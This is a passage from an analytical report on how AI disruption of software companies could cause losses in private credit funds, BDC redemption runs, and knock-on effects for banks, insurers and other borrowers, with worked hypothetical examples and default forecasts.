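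This defence is weaker after an obsolescence shock, because the money for early repayments usually comes from a new lender, and a company like Halden won't find one. Suppose a fifth of Calder's loans are to software companies that can't refinance, and a quarter of its other loans are repaid during the year. If Calder uses that money to pay departing investors and reduce its debt, the software companies' share of its loans rises from 20% to 25%. The remaining investors are less exposed to risk from the fund's borrowing than in the first example, but they own a worse set of loans.

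### Why it can pay to leave early

A fund buys back shares at its stated NAV, which for private loans is an estimate. Suppose Calder's net assets are worth $90 million, not the stated $100 million. Because Calder has borrowed, an error of only about 6% in the value of its loans would cause that gap. Apollo and FS KKR differed by much more than that in how they valued Medallia's debt.

When investors redeem 5% of the shares, Calder pays $5 million for shares worth $4.5 million. The remaining investors bear the entire difference, and each dollar of their stated value is now backed by 89.5 cents of assets instead of 90. If the manager keeps the stated price unchanged and redeems 5% of the shares every quarter for a year, this falls to 87.7 cents. The cap keeps the loss small, at about 2.5% over the year for investors who stay.

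An investor who suspects the error therefore has an incentive to ask for their money back even if they don't need it. Suppose other investors have asked to redeem 20% of the fund's shares, so the fund pays a quarter of each request. Someone with a small holding who asks to redeem all of it gets 25 cents on the dollar at full price and keeps shares worth 67 cents, for a total of 92 cents, compared with 89.5 cents for someone who doesn't ask. The request costs nothing, and if the fund is sound, the investor loses very little by making it.

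If every investor asked to withdraw everything, each would get 5 cents at full price and keep shares worth 85 cents, and nobody would be better off than before. But an investor who expects the others to ask would be foolish not to ask too. As in a bank run, each person's reason to act gets stronger as more people do the same, which economists call strategic complementarity.

The cap also gives investors a reason to request more than they want. An investor who wants $25,000 back and expects the fund to pay a quarter of each request would have to request $100,000. As defenders of the funds point out, headline figures such as the requests for 39% of OTIC's shares therefore overstate how much investors want to withdraw.

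When a fund sells loans in a hurry, investors lose more by staying. Powell puts the gap between buying and selling prices at about 1.5% for corporate loans on average and 3% for those that few investors hold. A fund that accepts 3% less on a $10 million sale loses $300,000, and the remaining investors bear that loss.

Some investors had a simpler reason to leave, even if they thought the loans were fine. Shares in listed BDCs were trading below NAV in early 2026, so an investor could redeem from a perpetual BDC at full NAV and buy a listed one with similar loans for less.

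### Did funds with more software lose more money?

Fang and colleagues tested whether investors behaved this way when worry about software borrowers emerged around the second quarter of 2025. They compared funds with more software lending than the median, typically 25% to 30% of the portfolio, with the rest. After the worry began, quarterly net flows at the software-heavy funds fell by 2.7% of net assets relative to the others. For a fund with $10 billion of net assets, that is $270 million a quarter.

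A run should be worst where investors lose the most by staying. The drop was indeed larger at software-heavy funds with fewer liquid assets, more debt, higher borrowing costs or a more inflated NAV. High debt added 8.2 percentage points to the effect, and high borrowing costs added 4.4.

Withdrawals can't explain all of the 8.2-point drop, since most funds pay out no more than 5% a quarter. Much of it must reflect new investors staying away, an effect that can be large for a young fund that had been growing quickly. New investors have good reason to avoid a fund with an inflated NAV, because they would overpay for their shares, but that isn't a run. The sample is also small, at 59 funds, so comparisons that divide them by both software lending and debt depend on a handful of funds in each group.

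Wang's results match those of Fang and colleagues on software but not on debt. Software lending was the strongest predictor of withdrawal requests, but funds with less debt received more requests, as did funds whose cash flow covered their dividends. Investors seem to have been acting more out of nervousness than after a careful search for the weakest fund. Requests were also higher at funds with more individual investors, and the largest funds had more such investors. The debt results don't strictly conflict, because Wang looked at requests across all funds, while Fang and colleagues looked at whether debt worsened the outflows caused by software. Still, Wang's finding is a reason to doubt that investors were reacting mainly to the costs in Fang and colleagues' theory.

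### AI, smaller dividends or First Brands?

Investors were worried about more than software. The car-parts maker First Brands and the car dealer and lender Tricolor both went bankrupt in September 2025, for reasons other than AI. MSCI says their failures raised broad concerns about how carefully private lenders had checked their borrowers.

Private credit was also paying less. Aztec Group, which provides services to investment funds, says that falling interest rates made floating-rate loans less attractive. Rosa Del Mar's *Asset-Liability Mismatch And Run Dynamics In Semi-Liquid Private Credit Vehicles* (2026) reports that several large non-traded BDCs cut their dividends by about 10% in the fourth quarter of 2025, but it appears to summarise a single podcast, so it is weak evidence. Withdrawal requests at the six largest funds rose from 2.1% to 4.3% at the time.

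A cut of that size can happen without any loans going bad. Calder earns floating interest on about $175 million of loans and pays it on $80 million of debt. If the benchmark rate falls by one percentage point, its annual income falls by about $0.95 million. If Calder had been paying investors 10% a year, or $10 million, it would have to cut the dividend by nearly a tenth.

As with loan prices, comparisons help separate the causes. The 2.7-point gap that Fang and colleagues measured is only a rough estimate of the effect of software fears alone, because software-heavy funds may also have had more individual investors.

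Blue Owl's two funds share a manager and a reputation, but third-quarter withdrawal requests were 39% at the technology fund and 16.8% at the broader one. Listed BDCs had shown the same pattern early in the year, when the shares of those with more software loans fell further.

Goldman's fund faced the same interest rates and news about First Brands, yet investors asked to redeem only 2% to 3% of its shares. General worries about private credit were evidently not enough to cause a rush everywhere, but they probably explain why redemption requests were already rising in 2025 and why investors were quick to believe bad news about software.

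Investors were reacting to what AI might do, since few software loans had gone bad. Blue Owl's listed technology fund had stopped recording interest on software loans that made up 0.6% of its portfolio at cost. Blue Owl told analysts that its software borrowers were performing steadily, though refinancing could become a bigger risk later.

### Do caps prevent a run?

Fund managers argue that the caps worked as intended in 2026. Investment Officer's *The Blue Owl saga has become a real-time test of semi-liquid funds* describes the caps as a way to avoid selling loans at distressed prices and to protect long-term investors. PGIM, itself an asset manager, says that every firm that created such a fund first discussed at length how vulnerable the fund would be to a run. PGIM blames the funds' concentration in software more than their structure.

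GlobalCapital's *In the software meltdown, it's not the liquidity, stupid* makes a similar case. It acknowledges that withdrawals and the resulting sales can scare more investors into leaving, but argues that funds will probably avoid panic and fire sales if they keep paying withdrawals at a reasonable rate on the agreed terms.

The amounts involved support the managers' argument. If every perpetual BDC and interval fund paid out 5% of its net assets and took in no money, about $12 billion would leave in a quarter, less than 1% of US private credit loans. Without a cap, a fund with OTIC's withdrawal requests would have had to raise cash equal to 39% of its net assets at once. It could have done this only by selling its best loans at whatever price buyers offered.

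Brian Moriarty of Morningstar, quoted by Investment Officer, calls the funds "a classic asset-liability mismatch" because they offer quarterly withdrawals from assets that don't trade quarterly. The cap lets the fund survive that mismatch, but it doesn't make an inflated NAV fair or stop investors from asking for their money early. Promptly cutting the stated value would do more to address both problems. If Calder had reduced its NAV from $100 million to $90 million, departing investors would have received what their shares were worth, and nobody would have gained by leaving first.

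A perpetual BDC under severe pressure can also refuse all withdrawals. This stops the outflow immediately, but Rosa Del Mar describes managers as reluctant to restrict withdrawals because they also need investors to trust the rest of their business. Few people would put new money into a fund that had stopped paying, and investors in the manager's other funds might ask to withdraw while they still could.

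In Australia, Metrics Credit Partners, which manages about A$40 billion, froze withdrawals from some of its unlisted funds in 2026. Its auditor, KPMG, had declined to approve the accounts of three related listed funds, partly because it disagreed with the valuation of commercial property investments. That dispute didn't involve AI, but a similar one over the value of software loans could lead a US fund to freeze withdrawals, since a manager can't safely buy back shares at a price its auditor doesn't accept.

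Glenn Schorr, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore, said that weak demand for new shares might now be a more persistent problem for non-traded BDCs than withdrawals, because wealth managers and their clients could take time to return to direct lending. A fund can slow withdrawals but has no equivalent way to bring in new investors, and without their money it has less to lend.

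## How could losses reach banks, insurers and other borrowers?

Losses on software loans are more likely to hurt other companies that need to borrow than to bring down a bank or an insurer. Banks lend to private credit funds on terms that make the funds' investors lose money first, and life insurers rarely have to pay their customers early. But a fund that has lost money can protect itself by lending less, and it may turn away companies in other industries as readily as software companies.

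### How much banks have lent to private credit

Banks had committed $2.6 trillion of credit to non-bank financial companies by the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve. About a quarter of this, $650 billion, was for private equity funds, BDCs and other private credit vehicles. Commitments to this group grew by 17% in 2025. Most of the total has little to do with private credit, since it also includes commitments to mortgage lenders, consumer lenders, brokers and insurers.

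Even the $650 billion figure includes more than private credit. Private equity funds often borrow for a few months to buy a company before their investors send the cash. *Large US banks’ lending to private equity funds reaches $239bn* (Buttle, 2026) reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America accounted for 80% of the latest quarterly increase in such lending.

Narrower counts give much smaller totals. The FSB collected figures from its members on credit lines to private credit funds, but noted that commercial data suggested the total was more than twice as large. A Boston Fed study, reported in American Banker's *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit*, covered only BDCs. The research firm Continuum Economics cites an IMF estimate that combines private equity and private credit.

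| Who borrows from the banks | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| BDCs | Over $50 billion committed, about $35 billion of it drawn | Boston Fed, in American Banker |
| Private credit funds | About $220 billion, drawn and undrawn | FSB |
| Private equity and private credit | $497 billion in mid-2025 | IMF, in Continuum Economics |
| Private equity funds, BDCs and private credit | About $650 billion committed | Federal Reserve |
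| All non-bank financial companies | $2.6 trillion committed | Federal Reserve |

The Boston Fed's figure for BDCs looks low. BDCs had about $440 billion of assets at the end of 2024, and the typical one financed roughly a quarter of its assets with bank debt, according to *Private Credit and Financial Stability* (Chernenko and Scharfstein, 2025). That would put their bank debt near $110 billion, three times what the Boston Fed counted as drawn. The Boston Fed may have missed loans to BDCs' subsidiaries or loans from foreign banks.

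All of these amounts are small compared with the banks themselves. If banks lost 10% of the full $650 billion, which would be extraordinary for secured lending, the $65 billion loss would equal about 2% of US banks' equity. At the end of 2025 their bond holdings were already worth $300 billion less than book value, and the banking system was coping. (The nearly $1 trillion of bank exposure in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) mostly concerns the financing of AI infrastructure, which is a different risk.)

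### Why banks would lose money last

For every $100 of assets, the typical BDC is funded by about $50 of equity, $25 of bonds and $25 of bank loans. The bank loans usually have a first claim on collateral, while most of the bonds are unsecured. If the banks' claim covered everything the BDC owned, its assets would have to lose three quarters of their value before the banks lost anything.

A bank that lends to a fund often has a claim on only some of the fund's loans. Suppose Calder, the hypothetical fund that borrowed to pay departing investors, pledges $60 million of its loans to a bank and borrows $36 million, or 60 cents for each dollar pledged. A fifth of the pledged loans, or $12 million, are to software companies. If all of those become worthless, the remaining $48 million of loans still cover the $36 million Calder owes the bank.

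Calder may be in trouble long before that. Contracts like this typically let the bank stop counting a loan as collateral if its borrower is struggling. If the bank excludes the $12 million of software loans, it will lend only 60% of $48 million, and Calder will have to repay $7.2 million or pledge other loans. This makes the bank safer, but Calder loses some of its credit line just when it may need cash.

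Many funds could need cash at the same time because their investors read the same news and they lend to many of the same companies. BDCs have also promised their borrowers more credit, worth 12% of the average BDC's assets, and worried companies tend to draw on such promises while they can, as they did in 2008 and 2020. Banks could afford to lend BDCs the cash. If BDCs drew all the bank credit still available to them in the Boston Fed's count, they would take about $15 billion. Funds close to their debt limits would probably draw less because they would be trying to reduce their debt.

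### The 150% rule

A BDC's assets must be worth at least 150% of its debt when it borrows more or pays a dividend. The minimum was 200% until 2018, when BDCs were allowed to choose the lower one, and most did. Falling below 150% does not by itself require a BDC to sell loans. But banks often write a similar or stricter limit into their contracts with BDCs, and can demand repayment if a BDC breaches it.

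If d is a BDC's debt for each dollar of net assets, the fall in asset value that takes it to the limit is:

fall = 1 − 1.5 × d ÷ (1 + d)

A BDC with $100 million of net assets and $100 million of debt has $200 million of assets. It reaches the limit if those assets fall 25%, to $150 million. With $120 million of debt, it has $220 million of assets and reaches the limit if they fall about 18%, to $180 million. Calder could have withstood a 33% fall before its year of withdrawals, but only a 20% fall afterwards.

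Software losses alone would rarely push a BDC this far. If a quarter of its assets were software loans and its debt equalled its net assets, those loans would all have to become worthless. At the higher level of debt, they would have to lose 73% of their value. A breach becomes much more likely if other loans lose value too.

### What a severe recession would do to BDCs

Chernenko and Scharfstein simulated a shock of that kind for 116 BDCs that hold 94% of the sector's assets. They based it on the 2008 financial crisis and one of the Federal Reserve's stress tests for banks. In the simulation, the annual default rate peaks at 16.6%, the average of the 2009 rates for companies rated B and for those rated lower. Yields on the BDCs' loans rise by as much as 10 percentage points relative to benchmark rates, which lowers the value of loans that borrowers are still repaying. Lenders recover 60%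 of what they are owed on defaulted loans, after 18 months. Investors in perpetual BDCs withdraw 5% a quarter for a year.

Chernenko and Scharfstein ran the simulation 50 times, varying how badly each industry did. The median BDC's assets fell from 208% of its debt to 161% after a year, then recovered. But 43 of the 116 BDCs, or 37%, reached the 150% limit at some point. As long as they could sell loans, none defaulted on its bank debt.

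Lenders might not be able to sell their loans, because some loan contracts forbid it and confidentiality agreements can stop a seller from telling a buyer much about the borrower. They also may not want to sell. JPMorgan once offered more than 90 cents on the dollar for a loan to Pluralsight, a struggling education software company, and the lenders refused, although some had already cut their valuations to 50 cents. Chernenko and Scharfstein therefore also ran a version in which BDCs could not sell any loans and banks did not demand immediate repayment.

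| Result | Listed BDCs | Perpetual BDCs | Private fixed-life BDCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in debt after two years, as a share of initial assets | 13.3% | 9.2% | 8.4% |
| The same, if borrowers draw half of their unused credit | 19.6% | 14.3% | 12.3% |
| The same, if BDCs cannot sell loans | 9.4% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| Highest share of BDCs below the limit, if they cannot sell loans | 57% | 45% | 18% |

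About half of the listed and perpetual BDCs were below the limit, but the banks lost nothing because they waited and loan values recovered. Something similar happened after 2008. The value of investments held by American Capital, then the largest BDC, fell from $11.5 billion to $6.8 billion in 15 months. The company was in breach of its debt terms for well over a year. Its creditors could have demanded their money, but they chose to wait, and the banks got it all back.

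Banks may gain less by waiting after an obsolescence shock than they do in the simulation, where yields begin to fall after a year, so a bank that waits ends up with better collateral. A loan to a company that AI has displaced might be worth even less by then, and 60% is an optimistic recovery rate for it. However, the simulated recession hits every industry, while an obsolescence shock might leave three quarters of a BDC's loans unharmed. Banks would probably avoid losses in both cases.

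### Do private debt funds have larger cushions?

Private debt funds hold more assets than BDCs, with $940 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes. *Private Credit Balance Sheets and Financial Stability* uses records from managers and investors to describe 1,267 such funds between 2000 and 2024, and 8,982 of their investments. It finds that the funds have few of the features that make banks fragile, but it does not include a stress test.

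The median fund had almost no debt. Among the 574 funds that reported using bank credit lines, equity averaged 65% of assets, weighted by fund size. Funds that had wound up lasted 11.6 years on average, while their investments lasted about five years, so they rarely had to sell anything to repay investors. Returns were also steady, with only one fund in 20 losing more than 3.8% a year.

Some funds borrowed much more than the average. In a tenth of the yearly records for funds with credit lines, equity was 27% of assets or less, so a loss of more than 27% of assets would have reached the fund's lenders. The sample also differs from the funds that lend most to software companies. Funds specialising in senior loans held only 19% of the sample's assets, and funds focused on property held 22%. Technology made up 11% of the individual investments, though some software companies may be classified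 under healthcare or industrials.

The paper also acknowledges that private credit grew in fairly good times. Funds mostly use bank credit lines to cover the weeks before their investors send promised cash, but if those investors were short of money, this borrowing could turn into lasting debt. Banks might also support funds they have no legal duty to help. In 2007 and 2008, banks took back assets from off-balance-sheet vehicles they had set up, partly to protect their reputations.

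### Could banks be hurt indirectly?

A bank may be exposed to one failing software company in several ways. It might provide the company's credit line and also lend to the BDC that made the main loan, the private equity fund that owns the company, and a pension fund that invested in both the BDC and the private equity fund. The bank's lending to private credit funds would account for only part of this exposure. Wealth Professional reports that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, also distinguished limited direct lending from indirect connections.

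Shareholders seem to take banks' links to non-banks seriously. Bank of Canada's *Rapid growth in private credit has created vulnerabilities* cites New York Fed research from May 2026, which found that the shares of banks with more exposure to non-banks did worse during the recent stress. Investors may have expected losses on loans, or just lower fees from arranging fewer deals.

In June 2026 banks were competing to finance private lenders to commercial property, and offering better terms than a year earlier, according to *Banks sweeten deals as they vie for private credit’s business* (Bockmann, 2026). Regulators have also proposed letting banks hold less capital against some securitisations and corporate loans (Volkova, 2026, *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties*), which may encourage banks to lend more. Bank lending helps funds that need cash today, but more of it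 would leave banks with more to lose later.

### Insurers

US life insurers had $11.2 trillion of assets at the end of 2025. Their assets were high relative to their equity by historical standards, and the Federal Reserve says they have spent a decade buying more investments that are risky and hard to sell. They make private loans directly, invest in private credit funds and buy CLO notes. The FSB estimates that private credit makes up about 10% of life insurers' portfolios. That includes many kinds of loan, so the share lent to software companies is probably well below the fifth or more found in direct lenders' portfolios.

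Penrose, a hypothetical life insurer, has $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of equity. Its assets include $10 billion of private credit, and a pessimistic assumption is that a fifth of this is in software loans. If it lost 40% of the value of those loans, it would lose $800 million, or a tenth of its equity. That would be a bad year but would not threaten its policyholders. The senior CLO notes it holds would be safer than the software loans.

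A downgrade could hurt Penrose before any borrower missed a payment. Regulators require insurers to hold more capital against investments with lower credit ratings. If the rules required $2 of capital for each $100 of loans at their original rating and $20 after a severe downgrade, the capital required for Penrose's $2 billion of software loans would rise from $40 million to $400 million. Penrose might then have to raise money, sell the loans or stop buying new ones.

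Many private loans have private ratings, which the agency shows only to the lender and a few others. Outsiders can't easily check whether an agency is being generous, and an insurer has a reason to prefer a generous one. Agencies may therefore be slow to change private ratings, which gives the insurer more time but makes a sudden correction more likely.

Private equity groups have become closely involved with insurers. Apollo owns the annuity company Athene, for example, and KKR owns Global Atlantic. The FSB notes that insurers owned by asset managers may invest in the managers' own funds. This gives the funds long-term money, but one group may then make a loan, estimate its value and sell it to an insurer it controls. In February 2026 the US securities regulator accused a lender, Madison Capital Funding, of selling loans to funds it managed without taking reasonable steps to check that the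 prices were fair. The same conflict of interest arises when an insurer buys from its parent's funds.

Reinsurance makes some of the risk harder to see. An insurer can pay another company, often in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, to take on its promises to policyholders along with the investments that back them. *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?* (Berry, 2026) reports that life insurers have moved long-term obligations to offshore reinsurers and to subsidiaries set up for the purpose, and that there is concern about whether these insurers have set aside enough for claims. If a reinsurer fails, the original insurer normally still owes the policyholders, so losses on private loans held offshore could return to a US insurer that had already used its spare capital elsewhere.

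An insurer would have to sell quickly only if it suddenly needed cash. Annuity customers might cash in their contracts after bad news, though many would pay a penalty for withdrawing early. A reinsurance partner might demand collateral. Some insurers also borrow from investors who can refuse to renew. The Federal Reserve found that this and other non-traditional funding was growing faster than insurers' assets, though from a small base. Even if Penrose needed cash, it would sell government and corporate bonds first because they are much easier to sell than a loan to Halden.

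Most of Penrose's promises fall due over decades, so it can usually keep a loan until the borrower repays instead of selling a good loan at a bad price. If AI has permanently reduced the borrower's earnings, holding the loan won't prevent a loss, but the loss would reach Penrose slowly, as lower profits over several years. Penrose might respond by putting less money into new private credit funds, which would leave other companies with fewer places to borrow.

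### When sound companies can't borrow

A fund can stop lending well before it reaches its debt limit. For example, a BDC might have $100 million of net assets, $120 million of debt and a quarter of its assets in software loans. If half of those loans default and recover 30 cents on the dollar, and the other half lose 20% of their value, the fund's assets fall by 11%, from $220 million to $195 million. That is still 163% of its debt, so its banks are safe and the fund is within its debt limit.

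But Chernenko and Scharfstein assume that a BDC near the 150% limit uses all its spare cash to repay debt once its ratio falls to 165%. The fund would have to repay $45 million to bring its ratio back to 200% this way. If its healthy loans last four years on average, they bring in about $10 million a quarter, so it would have to stop making new loans for more than a year. One of the loans repaid to the fund might be the dental-chair maker's, and that company would then have to find another lender.

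In the simulated recession, BDCs cut their debt by about $44 billion over two years. Around 30% of this came from cash they already had, so they withdrew about $31 billion from lending, or roughly 2% of US private credit. The rest of private credit might shrink less because private debt funds have less debt. Even if all US private credit shrank by a tenth, the $140 billion reduction would equal about 1% of the debt of US nonfinancial companies. That is too small to cause a general credit crunch, but nearly all of it would fall on mid-sized companies with few other lenders.

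New lenders could fill part of the gap. Investors have promised more money to just under a third of BDCs, typically an amount equal to 27% of the fund's assets. Banks were also easing their lending standards at the end of 2025, so some companies could return to bank loans. But FinRegRag's *Evolving Private Credit* describes the typical private credit borrower as too indebted or too opaque for an ordinary bank loan.

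The chair maker has EBITDA of $30 million and owes $150 million, or 5 times EBITDA. If a bank lends 3.2 times EBITDA, the median for leveraged loans, it offers $96 million, and the owner has to find the other $54 million. The bank might lend more against the company's factory, stock and unpaid customer invoices. A consultancy or a chain of clinics with the same debt would have less to pledge. Doerr (2026), in *Financing the digital economy*, notes that private credit lends against cash flows and intangible assets, so companies with little else are the least able to replace it with a bank loan.

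Evidence from earlier shocks is stronger for harm to other borrowers than for large losses at banks or insurers. Kundu's study of the 2014 oil slump found such harm among companies with no connection to oil, though their lenders were CLOs, which follow different rules from private credit funds. But BDCs also cut back after the financial crisis. The 20 that Chernenko and Scharfstein studied reduced their debt from $12.3 billion in late 2008 to $6.6 billion two years later, though fewer companies want loans in a recession.

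Outside software, lenders had not pulled back in the same way by late 2026. In commercial property, CRE Daily's *Private Credit Redemptions Test CRE Lending Stability* warned that private lenders might lend less on buildings that owners are renovating or re-letting, but about a month later banks were offering those lenders cheaper loans. Continuum Economics' *U.S. Private Credit* (2026) forecast that banks would withstand further trouble in private credit, but that some companies would find it harder to borrow.

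Sound companies would be most vulnerable in 2028 and 2029, when the most BDC loans fall due across all industries. A chair maker that refinances in 2027 may not be affected by its lender's software losses, but if it waits until 2028, it could be asking for money just as the lender is finding out which software companies can't repay.

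## How large could the losses be if AI advanced fast?

US software companies owe roughly $500 billion. If half of that debt went into default and lenders recovered 30 cents on the dollar, they would lose $175 billion. Investors in some funds would lose much of their money, but little of the loss would reach US banks, which have about $3 trillion of combined equity. Total losses would be far larger only if AI also damaged many other kinds of business, or eliminated so many jobs that people stopped paying their debts.

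### Two forecasts of 15%

In February 2026 the Swiss bank UBS warned of default rates around 15% across private credit, and the asset manager Marathon warned of about the same rate for private credit's software loans alone. The UBS forecast is several times worse because it covers the whole market.

In UBS's initial severe case, "aggressive" disruption raises US default rates to 13% for private credit, 8% for leveraged loans and 4% for high-yield bonds, Bloomberg reported. Less than a month later, UBS raised the figures to 15%, 10% and 6%, according to Financial Planning's *Private credit fears deepen with UBS warning of 15% defaults*. (Bloomberg's *UBS Now Sees Private Credit Defaults Reaching 15% in Worst Case* (2026) mistakenly swaps the last two.) UBS cited "a clearer catalyst", meaning rapid and severe AI disruption, but the main change in those weeks was that fears about AI and the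 economy had grown.

Bloomberg's reports don't specify whether the 15% default rate is for one year or the total over several. UBS compared it with a current rate of 3% to 5%, which is normally an annual measure, so the 15% is probably annual too. At 15% a year, 39% of borrowers would default within three years. If 15% were instead the total over three years, the annual rate would be about 5%, the top of UBS's range for current defaults.

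It is possible to work out what UBS's severe case requires of the companies most exposed to AI:

overall default rate = exposed share × their default rate + remaining share × normal default rate

UBS estimated that up to 35% of private credit was exposed to AI disruption. If the other 65% defaulted at 4% a year, about 35% of the exposed companies would have to default in a single year for the overall rate to reach 15%, the severe case. If AI hurt only software companies, which account for 22% of loans, more than half of them would have to default that year. The severe case therefore depends on AI also disrupting many businesses outside software.

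Marathon's forecast is much milder. Cobalt Intelligence's *Marathon's Richards Fears 15% Direct Loan Software Defaults* reports that Marathon's chief executive, Bruce Richards, said software defaults could exceed 15% and the rate for all direct lending could reach 5% to 6% over the next few years. If software is a fifth of direct lending, a 15% default rate there contributes 3 percentage points of the overall rate, and other borrowers would have to default at about 3% to make up the rest. That is plausible as an annual rate, but as a three-year total it would mean only 1% a year, well below recent experience.

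KBRA expects AI to contribute to a modest increase in defaults, and thinks the direct lending vehicles it rates can absorb the losses without many rating changes. A rating measures the risk to a vehicle's lenders, not its owners. A fund's owners could lose a fifth of their money without its noteholders losing anything, and that would be consistent with KBRA's forecast.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Likely period | Commercial interest |
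|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 13%, later 15%, of all private credit defaults in the severe case | One year | Advises clients on which credit funds to buy |
| Marathon | Over 15% of software direct loans default, and 5% to 6% of all direct loans | One year | Makes direct loans itself, in competition with software lenders |
| KBRA | A modest increase in defaults | Not given | Earns fees for rating the vehicles |

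These interests don't all favor the same conclusion. CVC Marathon's *DIRECT LENDING* promotes the firm's own loans to companies with stable cash flow and defensible markets, so a warning about rivals' software loans helps the firm's marketing. UBS had been recommending funds that make senior loans to larger companies. It cited Fitch data showing a default rate of 11.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025 for private credit borrowers with EBITDA below $25 million, and 2.4% for larger ones. A 15% default rate would therefore not be much of a change for lenders to the smallest companies.

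In UBS's more ordinary forecast, the strategist Matthew Mish expected rises of up to 4% in private credit defaults and 2.5% in leveraged loan defaults by the end of 2026, or $75 billion to $120 billion of new defaults, according to Thairath Online. The top of that range is about 4% of $2 trillion in private credit plus 2.5% of $1.5 trillion in leveraged loans. Investing.com's *Will private credit infect public markets?* reported that UBS later expected the private credit default rate to climb from 4.4% to between 9% and 10% by the end of the year. By August, Fitch's private credit default rate had reached 6.3%, but its rate for software companies was 0.6%. AI could still cause the software defaults Mish expected, but later than he forecast.

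### From defaults to dollars

The next table shows total losses over the life of the loans, to avoid confusion about annual rates. It applies the earlier loss formula to $500 billion of software loans, about $300 billion in private credit and $200 billion in leveraged loans.

| Share of software loans that default | Loss if lenders recover 60% | Loss if lenders recover 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 billion | $35 billion |
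| 30% | $60 billion | $105 billion |
| 50% | $100 billion | $175 billion |

About three quarters of BDCs' software lending goes to companies selling the kinds of product that AI can replace most directly. If only those borrowers defaulted, 13%, 40% and 67% of them would have to do so to match the three rows. A 13% default rate would amount to a few bad years for an indebted industry, while 67% would be a disaster on the scale of the one that hit printed directories. Low recoveries are most likely in the bottom row, because few buyers would want so many failing software companies at once.

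In the worst outcome, lenders lose 35% of what they lent to software companies. The figures below show how that would affect each kind of lender, assuming it holds typical software loans. A fund that chose worse loans would lose more.

| Lender | Software share of assets | Loss as a share of assets | Equity as a share of assets | Share of equity lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private debt fund with little borrowing | 20% | 7% | 80% | 9% |
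| Typical BDC | 25% | 9% | 50% | 18% |
| BDC specialising in software | 70% | 25% | 50% | 49% |
| CLO | 12% | 4% | 10% | 42% |

None of these lenders would run out of equity. CLO equity investors would do badly, but the senior notes that banks hold would not lose money. But Elkamhi and Nozawa estimated that a loss of about 4% would make 44% of CLOs fail their junior tests. A BDC that lost 18% of its equity would still be within the legal debt limit, but it would have about $1.20 of debt for each dollar of equity, up from $1, so its manager may repay some debt before making new loans.

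Loans to businesses outside software could add a lot to the losses. UBS's estimates imply that at least a tenth of private credit, or about $140 billion, has gone to non-software companies that AI threatens. There is no good figure for leveraged loans. If a tenth of that market has also gone to such companies, these loans total about $300 billion and bring all exposed lending, including software, to $800 billion. Defaults of 30% with recoveries of 60% would then cost lenders $96 billion. Defaults of 50% with recoveries of 30% would cost them $280 billion, or 9% of the value of all US leveraged loans and private credit.

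The UBS severe case is about as costly as the worst software outcome, but the losses come much faster. Applying its later default rates to both loan markets gives $365 billion of defaults in a year. If lenders recover half, they lose $183 billion, and they would have only one year's interest to offset the loss rather than four or five years' worth.

Whether these sums are large depends on the comparison. Bruce Flatt, the chief executive of Brookfield, which has its own credit business, said that private credit was small relative to the global credit market and that this was "not a systemic situation", Financial Planning reported. Oxford Economics' *What we know about private credit risks* (2026) agrees that a major threat to financial stability is unlikely. But it also notes that private credit is less than 3% of US private debt, and that subprime mortgages, the home loans to risky borrowers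 that set off the 2008 crisis, were a market of comparable size in 2006. That crisis came from trouble spreading to other kinds of credit. Flatt's comparison rules out a crisis caused by the direct losses alone, but not one caused by losses spreading in this way.

### Can AI outrun a three-year contract?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's ability by its time horizon. A system with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which are mostly in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

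A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year and about a thousandfold over a three-year software contract. If the trend continued, the horizon would pass 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work, by November 2028. Many software loans will be due around then. A lender who made a five-year loan in 2023 assessed the borrower's competition when AI systems could complete only short tasks.

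The time horizon is a poor predictor of how fast customers will leave. It mostly measures tasks whose answers a computer can check, and it is set at a 50% success rate, which is too low for a hospital's billing. Replacing software that holds a customer's main records is also slow, and contracts add further delay regardless of the technology.

Contracts slow the damage, as the hypothetical help-desk company Halden shows. Its customers sign three-year contracts, and a third of its $300 million revenue comes up for renewal each year. An AI product good enough to replace Halden's goes on sale on the first day of year 1. Halden's costs stay the same, and it needs EBITDA of about $80 million a year to cover interest, tax and investment.

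| Halden's EBITDA, $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It loses 10% of revenue at each renewal | 95 | 85 | 75 |
| It loses 30% of revenue at each renewal | 85 | 55 | 25 |

In the slower case, Halden pays its interest throughout and doesn't fall short of its full needs until the third year. In the faster case, it can't cover its $60 million of interest in the second year. By the end of that year, METR's measure would have grown about a hundredfold, but Halden's revenue would have fallen by only a fifth.

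A borrower can lose access to credit years before it loses revenue, because buyers and lenders don't have to wait for the contracts to end. If they expect Halden to lose 30% of its revenue eventually, they can reduce their offers immediately, since EBITDA would be heading for about $10 million unless the company cut its costs. In early 2026, technology loans fell from 95 to 93 cents on the dollar when few software companies had reported losing customers. Bloomberg reported that the German healthcare software company Dedalus paused a €1.3 billion loan because investors were worried about AI.

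Customers may also reduce a software company's earnings just by threatening to leave. In CitriniResearch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), a fictional memo from June 2028, a software supplier expects its usual 5% price increase. The customer's procurement manager mentions talking to OpenAI about building a replacement, and renews at a 30% discount. If all of Halden's customers did this, its EBITDA would follow the second row of the table, even though none of them had switched. Switching costs protect a software company better from departures than from discounts, since a customer can bargain without moving any records.

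Adoption could still be slow. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), the trading firm's reply to CitriniResearch, argues that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption". New technologies have usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. It cites a US survey in which the share of adults using AI at work every day was stable. Job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year.

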